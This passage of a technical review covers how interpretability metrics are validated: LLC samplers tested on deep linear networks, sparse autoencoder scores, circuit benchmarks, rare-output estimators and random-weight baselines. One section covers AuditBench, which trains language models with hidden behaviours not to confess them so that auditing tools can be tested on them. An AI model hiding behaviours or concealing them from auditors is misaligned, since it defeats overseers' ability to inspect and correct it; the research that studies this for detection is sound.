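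A more basic weakness of the test is that its reference values may be too low. Aoyagi's formula gives the minimum LLC over all solutions, but the networks were random solutions, whose true LLCs could have been higher. Lau and colleagues acknowledged this and expected the difference to be small. In the eight-weight example, an estimate of 1.5 at the point where W₂ is the identity would match the formula but be 25% too low. Close agreement with the formula could mean either that the true values were near the minimum or that the sampler underestimated them by about as much as they exceeded it.

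### Exact values at special and generic points

Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland removed this weakness in *From Global to Local* by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They used two kinds of solution, which they call special and generic, and gave all the layers in a network the same width.

A special point uses a single rank r, drawn between zero and half the width. Every layer is a diagonal matrix with r ones followed by zeros, so all the layers discard the same directions. The point lies where many families of solutions meet, and its LLC is the minimum that Aoyagi's formula gives. For a generic point, each layer gets its own random number of ones, with the rows and columns shuffled, and the layers are redrawn until their product isn't zero. This second method can produce a special point by chance, but its points are less degenerate on average.

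Matrices of ones and zeros don't resemble trained weights, so the next step is to replace each W_i with P_iW_iP_(i−1)⁻¹, where the P matrices are random and invertible. The P matrices cancel between neighbouring layers, and the LLC doesn't change. Hitchcock and Hoogland keep the factor by which the P matrices stretch or shrink any direction between about 0.6 and 1.6, because more extreme factors could make the weights numerically unstable.

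To find the LLC of a generic point, they record the rank of every product of consecutive layers. These ranks determine which families of solutions contain the point, and the LLC follows from the family with the fewest constraints, as in the eight-weight example. The number of families grows so quickly with width and depth that this is practical only up to about 10,000 parameters. The special points have no such limit, and Hitchcock and Hoogland tested them in four size classes named 100K, 1M, 10M and 100M. The generic values are also slightly less certain, because they rely on the constraint-counting rule holding at every solution. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved the rule for the minimum and said they expected it to hold elsewhere.

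### Five samplers on the same networks

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with four alternatives. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD are preconditioned, and AdamSGLD also smooths the gradient over recent steps. SGHMC (stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) gives the parameters momentum, which is damped by friction. SGNHT (the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat) adjusts that friction as it runs. Each estimate used the last 10% of a single 50,000-step chain.

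Relative error is (λ − λ̂)/λ, so a positive error is an underestimate. At special points, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But small and large steps bias the estimate in opposite directions, so a sweep from one extreme to the other will usually pass through the right answer. The width of the accurate range is better evidence than a single accurate step size, because a researcher working on a real model can't see where the error is zero. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD had the widest ranges, with low average error and low variance. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs diverged.

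The advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million, and less clear at 100,000. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the scale of the problem. A sampler chosen on a small model may therefore be wrong for a large one.

They also measured how often the estimates ranked two networks correctly. For the larger classes, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over a wider range of step sizes. Both samplers ranked networks well at smaller steps than they needed for accurate values, so a sampler that underestimates every network's LLC can still rank them correctly. But this task was fairly easy. By Aoyagi's formula, the true LLCs in the 10M class can range from about 66,000 to 1.9 million, and most pairs will be far apart, whereas two neighbouring checkpoints of one model may differ by a few percent.

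To compare the two kinds of point, they ran all five samplers on networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

| Sampler | Special points (more degenerate) | Generic points (less degenerate) |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | Slightly high | Too high |
| AdamSGLD | Slightly high | Too high |
| SGHMC | Accurate | Accurate, with less spread |
| SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate, with less spread |

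SGLD underestimates the LLC at more degenerate points, while the two adaptive samplers overestimate it at less degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. No single correction factor would fix either problem, because the error depends on how degenerate the point is, which is what the LLC is supposed to measure. If a model moved during training from a more degenerate point to a less degenerate one, SGLD's estimate would start too low and end about right, while RMSPropSGLD's would start about right and end too high. Both would exaggerate the rise in the LLC, and using SGLD on the first checkpoint and RMSPropSGLD on the second would exaggerate it even more.

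These are close to best-case results, since Hitchcock and Hoogland chose each sampler's step size by how accurately the sampler recovered the true values. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall on these small networks but fell behind the adaptive samplers at special points in the large ones. Nobody can yet check whether they also fall behind at generic points in large networks, because the exact values there take too much compute to calculate.

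### Failures that are visible and failures that aren't

Every sampler fails if the step size is large enough, so it matters whether the user can detect the failure. When RMSPropSGLD's step size is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above half the number of parameters, the highest LLC that theory allows, and the loss along the chain shows large spikes. Hitchcock and Hoogland count this sudden failure as an advantage because the user can notice it even when the true LLC is unknown. AdamSGLD was about as accurate in their tests, but it gets worse gradually and its loss curves show no obvious sign of the problem.

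At special points, plain SGLD returned estimates that were too low but otherwise unremarkable. Raising the step size didn't correct the estimates and mainly caused more runs to break down. Checking whether an estimate exceeds the theoretical maximum won't catch this error, because an underestimate never does. Discarding divergent runs doesn't solve the problem either, because the remaining runs may have the same bias.

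Hitchcock and Hoogland saw similar behaviour in a small language model, a four-layer transformer without the usual feed-forward layers. They estimated the LLC of an attention head throughout training at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves, and when the step was too large it returned "not a number" (an undefined result). SGLD's curves changed with the step size, but individual values could look reasonable, so someone who had tried only one step size would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The head's true LLC is unknown, so the experiment can't show whether RMSPropSGLD was accurate, but some of SGLD's values must have been wrong because they differed for the same head.

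### What linear networks leave out

In a deep linear network, the smallest LLC is exactly half the number of constraints on the solutions, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call these networks "mildly singular". In other models it can be much lower. Lau and colleagues give an example with one parameter, which blends two functions in the proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. If the second function is the target, the only constraint is w = 0, so the linear rule would give 1/2. But the loss grows like w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. Real networks also have kinds of degeneracy that depend on the data. For example, if a ReLU unit's input is negative on every example, its output is always zero, and its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the loss. Tests on deep linear networks don't show whether a sampler works in these cases.

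Exact values for nonlinear networks are still scarce. Aoyagi has extended the analysis to three-layer networks with ReLU units, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only bounds. An upper bound can show that an estimate is too high, but SGLD's usual error at special points is to estimate too low, which an upper bound can't detect.

Two partial checks are possible without the true value. Furman and Lau compared SGLD on a ReLU network of fewer than 1,000 parameters with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step, and the two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This supports the use of small batches, but both estimates use the same formula and would share any error in it. The second check uses a symmetry of ReLU networks, in which multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by it leaves the network's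 function and its LLC unchanged. Furman and Lau's estimate also stayed the same as they varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude, but to achieve this they set each layer's step size by hand from the constant, and nobody knows the equivalent constants for a trained model.

Proofs that SGLD eventually samples the right distribution generally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that, and any fixed step size overshoots far enough from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that their successful results therefore have no theoretical explanation. The chains seem to work because they stay near their starting point, but no one has proved how near they must stay or how long they will stay there.

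The settings of a sampler that passes on linear networks with 100 million parameters may not suit a transformer of the same size. Lau and colleagues found that the best step size varied even among linear networks of similar size. They used a step size of 0.00000005 for linear networks of about a million parameters, and 0.001 with a different temperature for a transformer of 3.4 million. At the linear networks' temperature, a step size of 0.001 would make the sampler diverge in any direction with a curvature above about 0.06. With a step size of 0.00000005, noise would move each weight by only about 0.003 over the transformer's 200 draws, and the estimate would be close to zero.

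## Planting structure in a model and scoring the metric on finding it

No theorem gives the correct value for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) score, or the correct result for a tool that searches a model for hidden behaviour. Researchers can still test these metrics against a known answer by planting a feature, a circuit or a behaviour in a dataset or a model, running the metric, and measuring how much of the planted structure it recovers. For rare outputs they don't need to plant anything, because enough plain sampling gives the answer.

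### Artificial activations with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scaled up the artificial activations of their earlier work from 50 known features to 16,384. Each feature is a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To make one activation, the generator picks which features fire (about 34 on average), draws a strength for each, and adds up the directions. Most of the features belong to trees that imitate families of concepts. For example, a "golden retriever" feature can fire only if "dog" does, and "dog" and "bird" can't fire together. The SAE trains only on the sums. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso grade it by pairing each of its directions with a different true one, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averaging the cosine similarities, so a perfect match scores 1.

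Chanin used this dataset to audit SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE scores, with three tests. The first measured rerun noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For the second, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the artificial activations and correlated each score with the SAEs' true quality. The third followed SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to see whether the scores improved and could distinguish the SAEs.

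The three kinds of score that went through all three tests were sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR starts with a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender. It deletes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears. TPP deletes the features that matter most for recognizing one profession and measures how much more this harms recognition of that profession than of others. Users of SCR and TPP must choose how many features to delete, usually 10.

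| Score | Variation between reruns | Correlation with true quality | Trend as SAEs train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | +0.49 to +0.87 | Rises |
| TPP | 3–39% | −0.03 deleting 10 features, +0.60 deleting 500 | Rises deleting 10, falls deleting 50 or more |
| SCR | 3–6% | +0.65 deleting 10 features, −0.64 deleting 500 | Falls for two of four SAEs deleting 10, for all four deleting 50 or more |

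Chanin concludes that nobody should use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs. In one of the clearest failures, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built by hand from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even when deleting the usual 10 features. TPP's problem is partly noise. With 50 features deleted, its average score was 0.094, and two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

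The most reliable score was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It varied by about 0.2% between reruns, but even sae-probes separated similar SAEs poorly. When the SAEs differed in a single setting, only seven of 34 measurements distinguished them clearly better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error also separated very different SAEs most clearly. But in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier experiment with 50 features, it was lower for the wrong dictionary, so a metric can separate SAEs well without measuring the right thing.

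A score can also do well in these tests without depending on the SAE's decoder. The encoder determines which features are active, and the decoder stores their directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that its features no longer had their own directions. The sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while SCR dropped from 0.208 to about zero.

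The noise in SCR differs from model to model, so the smallest meaningful difference has to be worked out separately for each one. With 500 features deleted, SCR varied between reruns by 6% on one Gemma SAE, 27% on an SAE for the older and smaller GPT-2 Small, and 3% on one for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

SCR's correlation with true quality also varied with the artificial data. It was +0.90 on a variant where feature strengths varied more, and −0.10 on one where features fired more often. Chanin considers this difference too large to be sampling noise. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and swapping the best and worst of five lowers a rank correlation from +1 to −0.6, so the results from the 35 SAEs are stronger evidence.

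### Transformers with a known algorithm

A circuit is a set of components in a network that together carry out a task. To score a method for finding circuits, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known. But most of the resulting network's weights and activations are zero, and unlike features in trained models, its features never share dimensions. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that such networks are too unrealistic for tuning a circuit-finding method.

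They instead train a new transformer to copy the internal steps of the compiled one. During training, they take a component of the compiled model and its counterpart in the new one, and replace the activations of both with those from a different input. They penalize the new model if the two models' outputs then differ. Components outside the intended circuit could still contribute to the output without penalty, so Gupta and colleagues also replace the activations of those components and penalize any change in the output. They train their main models until both checks succeed on every validation example. InterpBench contains 86 transformers, 85 of which copy compiled programs.

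They then tested five circuit-finding methods, mainly on 16 of these models. ACDC, which removes connections that don't affect the output, beat a method that learns which whole components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison of the two, based on circuits that people had worked out by hand, was much less clear. A fast gradient-based approximation did poorly, but a refined version did nearly as well as ACDC.

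Later papers have extended the collection. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what 163 components do across 84 circuits, which makes it possible to score explanations of components as well as their locations. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) covers 17 tasks, from multiplying five-digit numbers to language processing.

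Planting can fail, however. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to InterpBench. Of the trained transformers, 21 didn't reproduce their program on new inputs, and another program took too long to compile, which left eight. If the failed transformers had been kept, a circuit-finding method would have lost points for missing circuits that weren't there. But discarding them may tilt the benchmark toward programs that transformers learn easily.

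### Models with a planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models that have hidden behaviours and have been trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigates each model using a chosen set of tools, and a tool's score depends on how often the agent succeeds with it. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other AI models to write varied prompts, although tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped.

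The score therefore depends on both the tool and the agent using it. A more capable agent might use the internal tools more effectively and reverse the ranking, so replacing the agent changes the estimator even if every tool stays the same.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of whether 13 AuditBench models showed their planted behaviours, using two criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than Qwen3-14B, which lacked the planted behaviour, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed.

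Their auditing method then worked on all seven. If they had used all 13 and the method had failed on the other six, its score would have been 54%, and they couldn't have told whether the method or the planting had failed. Seven is still a small sample, since a method that works 65% of the time would succeed on all seven about once in 20 attempts. Screening also removes the weakest behaviours, which are likely to be the hardest to find, so the result applies only to strong ones.

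### Brute force as the reference

Plain sampling gives the true probability of a rare output if enough samples are taken. Wu and Hilton ran transformers with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words. They counted how often each token was the model's top prediction and, for each model and distribution, selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how well the estimators could recover these probabilities from about 65,000 runs.

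One of them, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position in the text and uses the model's gradient to propose a replacement token that should make the target output more likely. A rule for accepting or rejecting proposals makes the walk visit each input x in proportion to

p(x) · exp(M(x)/T)

where p(x) is the input's ordinary probability, M(x) is the model's score for the target token, and T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the walk on inputs with high scores, while a high one keeps it close to the ordinary distribution. To undo the bias, the estimator weights each successful input in proportion to exp(−M(x)/T).

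Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5. They chose among them using 100 tokens that were more common, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. This is sensible because probabilities in that range take much less compute to check on a new model. The best temperature sometimes changed with model size. For text in capital letters it was 3.34 with one layer, 1.5 with two and 1 with four, but for hexadecimal strings it was 0.67 in all three models.

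They scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate has a loss of 1.4. The table gives average losses, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolating from activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens changed independently | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
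| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The simpler form of importance sampling was best on the smallest model and clearly worse than Metropolis–Hastings on the largest. Wu and Hilton believe this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. A researcher who tested only the one-layer model would have used the wrong method on the next size.

These losses include a correction that wouldn't be available in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu instead scored the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the average loss on the four-layer model was 857 for extrapolation and 279,000 for Metropolis–Hastings. The size of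 that gap depends on the penalty for a zero, but the two methods rank in the opposite order from Wu and Hilton's test.

Brute-force reference values also have sampling error. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of about 48%. For a probability of one in ten million, the standard error is about 5%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the noisiest reference values, their estimator lost some of its lead over extrapolation. They also ran both methods five times on the same targets. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance in the error, so the runs agreed closely even where the estimates were badly wrong.

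*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same kind of check to complete harmful answers. For most queries, importance sampling with 1,000 samples agreed with brute-force sampling with 10,000. But 10,000 samples can't confirm the rarest estimates, which are far below one in 10,000.

### Planting at several sizes and strengths

Planting one strong structure in one model shows only that the metric can work. If the metric must be retuned for every model size, researchers need to plant the same kind of structure at several strengths in models of several sizes. They then plot the share of the planted structure that the metric recovers against strength, with a separate curve for each size.

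Researchers need to measure the strength of the planted structure without using the metric under test. For a hidden behaviour, the measure could be the share of trigger prompts that produce the behaviour, which they can lower by mixing ordinary examples into the training data. For a circuit, it could be how much the output changes when they disable the circuit. For a rare output, it could be the output's probability, computed by brute force. For the LLC, linear networks of different ranks provide a range of exact values.

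At each size, researchers should choose the metric's settings by the rule they plan to use on real models, without looking at the planted answers. They should also include models with nothing planted and repeat each condition several times. With 20 planted structures at each size, a recovery rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the rates at two sizes have to differ by about 30 points to be distinguishable.

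The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of models in which an auditing tool reports the planted behaviour.

| Trigger prompts that produce the behaviour | Small model | Large model, old settings | Large model, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 30% | 60 | 15 | 70 |
| 60% | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 100 |

A test with only the strongest plants would show a modest drop under the old settings that retuning fully reversed. With weaker plants the drop is much larger, from 60% to 15% in the third row. The new settings also produce six times as many false alarms, as the top row shows. To remove the successes expected from false alarms alone, we can compute (r − f)/(1 − f), where r is the recovery rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the third row this gives 58% for the small model and 57% for the large one with new settings. Retuning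 has restored the tool's sensitivity, but the additional false alarms make a positive result on the large model weaker evidence.

To plant structure of "the same strength" in models of different sizes, researchers have to decide whether that means the same number of features or the same overlap between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions in their artificial activations from 256 to 1,536 and kept 16,384 features throughout. With N random directions in D dimensions, a feature's largest overlap with any other is roughly √(2 ln N / D), so the overlap falls from about 0.28 to 0.11 across their range and the features become easier to separate. Keeping the overlap constant while doubling D would mean squaring N, from 16,384 to 268 million.

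Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap and found a failure that a single dataset would have hidden. As overlap increased, most SAE designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select features one at a time, reconstructed them better but recovered the true features less well. Someone looking only at reconstruction would have concluded that this design handled overlap best.

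### Whether planted structure resembles learned structure

Planting may leave traces that ordinary training doesn't, which would make the structure easier to find. AuditBench gives some support for this. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made the audit harder. If the method of planting matters this much, a behaviour that nobody planted could be harder to find than any of these.

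The other constructions have similar gaps. Each InterpBench model performs one task and has too few features for them to share dimensions. SynthSAEBench represents every feature as a direction, but real models may not represent all concepts this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap, so nobody knows what values to use for these in the artificial data.

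They reply that the benchmark is a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. The best SAE in their tests reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the information was available.

This argument lets us draw conclusions from failures, but few from successes. It is also weaker for metrics than for SAEs, because artificial data might lack something that a metric relies on in real text. That probably doesn't explain the failures of TPP and SCR, which also got worse during training on a real language model.

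Researchers can also measure how closely planted models resemble ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues compared InterpBench models with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. At each of a range of ACDC thresholds, they disabled the components ACDC had rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. On 11 tasks, the accuracy of InterpBench models followed that of the ordinary transformers more closely than compiled models' accuracy did.

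SynthSAEBench reproduces several known results from language models, such as one SAE design recovering features well despite poor reconstruction. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already knew of these results, so the match is less persuasive than a successful prediction would be.

A further check is to plant the same behaviour in different ways, such as through documents or demonstrations, and compare the tools' rankings. A tool that ranks first in each case is more likely to work on natural behaviours than one whose rank depends on how the behaviour was planted.

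Wu and Hilton's test largely avoids the problem because the rare outputs came from ordinary training. But the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and each output was a single token. Wu and Hilton point out that developers could easily filter out a single dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or actions in the world.

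## Checking what the metric reads when there is nothing to find

Besides planting structure, researchers need to check the metric against a baseline, either by running it where the property is absent or by comparing it with a simpler measure. The right baseline depends on what they want to claim.

| Claim | Baseline | What a matching reading means |
|---|---|---|
| Training put this structure in the model | The same architecture with random weights | The architecture or the input data can produce the reading |
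| The measuring tool learned to find this structure | The same tool with some parts fixed at random values | The score barely depends on what those parts learn |
| A change in the metric marks an event in training | A training run in which the event never happens | Ordinary training can produce the change |
| The metric is worth its cost | A cheaper measure of the same models | The cheaper measure would do |

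A good baseline removes the property being measured and leaves everything else in place. *PhysSAE* (2026), which looks for physical concepts in networks that solve physics equations, describes a baseline that was too weak because it shuffled a quantity's values between locations. Physical quantities vary smoothly across space, and so do the outputs of an untrained network. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, so every smooth concept scored higher than its shuffled version, whether or not training had put it there. The paper therefore uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as the baseline, and requires a score above the 95th percentile of their scores.

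Random weights can also be too weak a baseline. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested REVE, a model pretrained on recordings of brain activity, on telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia. REVE scored 0.767 and copies with random weights averaged 0.574, which suggests that pretraining helped a lot. But a simple classifier with handcrafted features scored 0.671, and REVE's lead over it was only half as large. For the LLC, the natural baseline that takes less compute is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how steeply a model's predictions change in each parameter direction.

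### Saliency maps and control tasks

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking them by randomizing a network's layers, starting from the output, and comparing the maps before and after. They reasoned that if a method's maps barely changed, the maps didn't depend on what the network had learned, and researchers should discard the method.

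A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorizing which word has which label. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the random labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so the larger probe's success at tagging is much weaker evidence about the model.

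The control also helped in choosing settings for the probe. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on random labels to 80.6% and left real accuracy almost unchanged. The control changed the comparison between two layers of the language model as well. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but their margin over the control was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

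*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same label every time, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control by shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position in a model's reasoning, so a probe can't beat the control by recognizing the position alone.

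### Sparse autoencoders on randomized transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weight check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of each:

- the published weights from before training began
- new weights throughout, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix
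- new weights drawn the same way, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) left in place.

They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's embedding with a fresh random vector every time the token appeared.

Their main score was auto-interpretability. One language model reads passages that activate an SAE feature and describes what they have in common. A language model is then given only that description and passages with certain tokens marked, and judges which marks match the feature's activity. The score is an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

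In many settings, the SAEs from trained and randomized models scored about the same on two versions of the auto-interpretability test and on standard measures of reconstruction. The models running on noise scored near chance on auto-interpretability, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure, but it can't reliably distinguish learned structure from the structure in a randomized transformer.

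The randomization method also mattered, since models with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more than the untrained originals did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights and redrawing preserves the new size. A researcher who used only the untrained originals might have mistaken an effect of weight size for an effect of learning.

One measure did separate trained models from randomized ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed lower in randomized ones. Many features of randomized models respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", so their descriptions are easy to write and check. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions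 well. But entropy can't replace the other scores, because it was also high for the models running on noise.

Auto-interpretability may also miss poor SAEs. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs with only four active features per token. These SAEs had clearly worse reconstruction than the full-sized ones but similar auto-interpretability scores.

### What random networks keep from their inputs

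One reply to these results is that a random network gets real structure from its inputs. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active in new directions, so an SAE that recovers them from the random network is working correctly. Text is likely to have this kind of structure because most words and concepts are rare.

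Heap and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it with small artificial datasets. They found some support for it, but also signs that random networks create structure of their own. Even Gaussian noise became easier to describe with a few active features after passing through a random two-layer network. The researchers don't know which effect matters more in transformers.

A similar reply applies to saliency maps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that if a network's lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no set of upper layers can respond to it. A correct map should therefore leave the grass blank before and after the upper layers are randomized. They also found that Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the randomization check but beat several other methods on a test that covers parts of the image and measures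 how the output changes. Maps of pure noise do very well on the randomization check because no two of them look alike.

If random transformers score as well as trained ones, a high score isn't evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. The SAE may still have done so, and Heap and colleagues say their results don't rule this out. Higher scores for trained transformers are also only limited evidence that the metric works, since it can respond to training without measuring the intended property.

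### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized the SAE. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and L0.

When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most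 common.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, while restricting what training could change. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's weights at random values. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

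Their headline figures compare the fully trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score. For interpretability, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether changing a few features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show that no single baseline did this well on every score.

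| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing uses only the features' activations, which come from the encoder. A random decoder can affect the score only indirectly, through training, and Chanin's audit had already found that shuffling a decoder barely changed it. The random encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline. When the probe uses one feature, the SAE with a random encoder keeps about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance (0.5), while the SAE with a random decoder keeps 87%. Even 62% is a lot for features with random activation patterns. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among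 tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by luck.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any given feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the feature. The best match among 73,728 random directions would be only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen decoder has essentially no chance of aligning with a given feature, but their calculation is for a similarity of at least 0.8, and a decoder that can reach 0.6 still has plenty of room to learn. Raising the limit to 0.95 lowers the possible similarity to about 0.31, and the causal editing score falls from 0.73 to 0.68.

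The baselines therefore do not match fully trained SAEs overall. In tests with three runs per condition, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Interpretability scores came from a single run, and only about 30% of the random encoder's features scored above 0.7. But the gaps are often so small that a respectable score is weak evidence of what the SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs, and suggest that new SAE designs should first be shown to clearly beat these baselines.

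### Training runs in which the event never happens

Random weights are a poor baseline for the LLC. An untrained network isn't near a minimum of the loss, so the sampler can drift to lower loss and return a meaningless number. The main claim about the LLC also concerns how it changes during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reports that turning points in the LLC curve divide training into stages, most of which coincide with new structure or behaviour. The language model in that paper first learned which words tend to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and then developed a circuit that continues patterns seen earlier in the text.

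*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly matched changes in the LLC to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict an event. Matching afterwards is risky because a long training run contains many events and a wavy curve has many turning points, so some will coincide by chance. A run without the event shows how much the LLC changes anyway.

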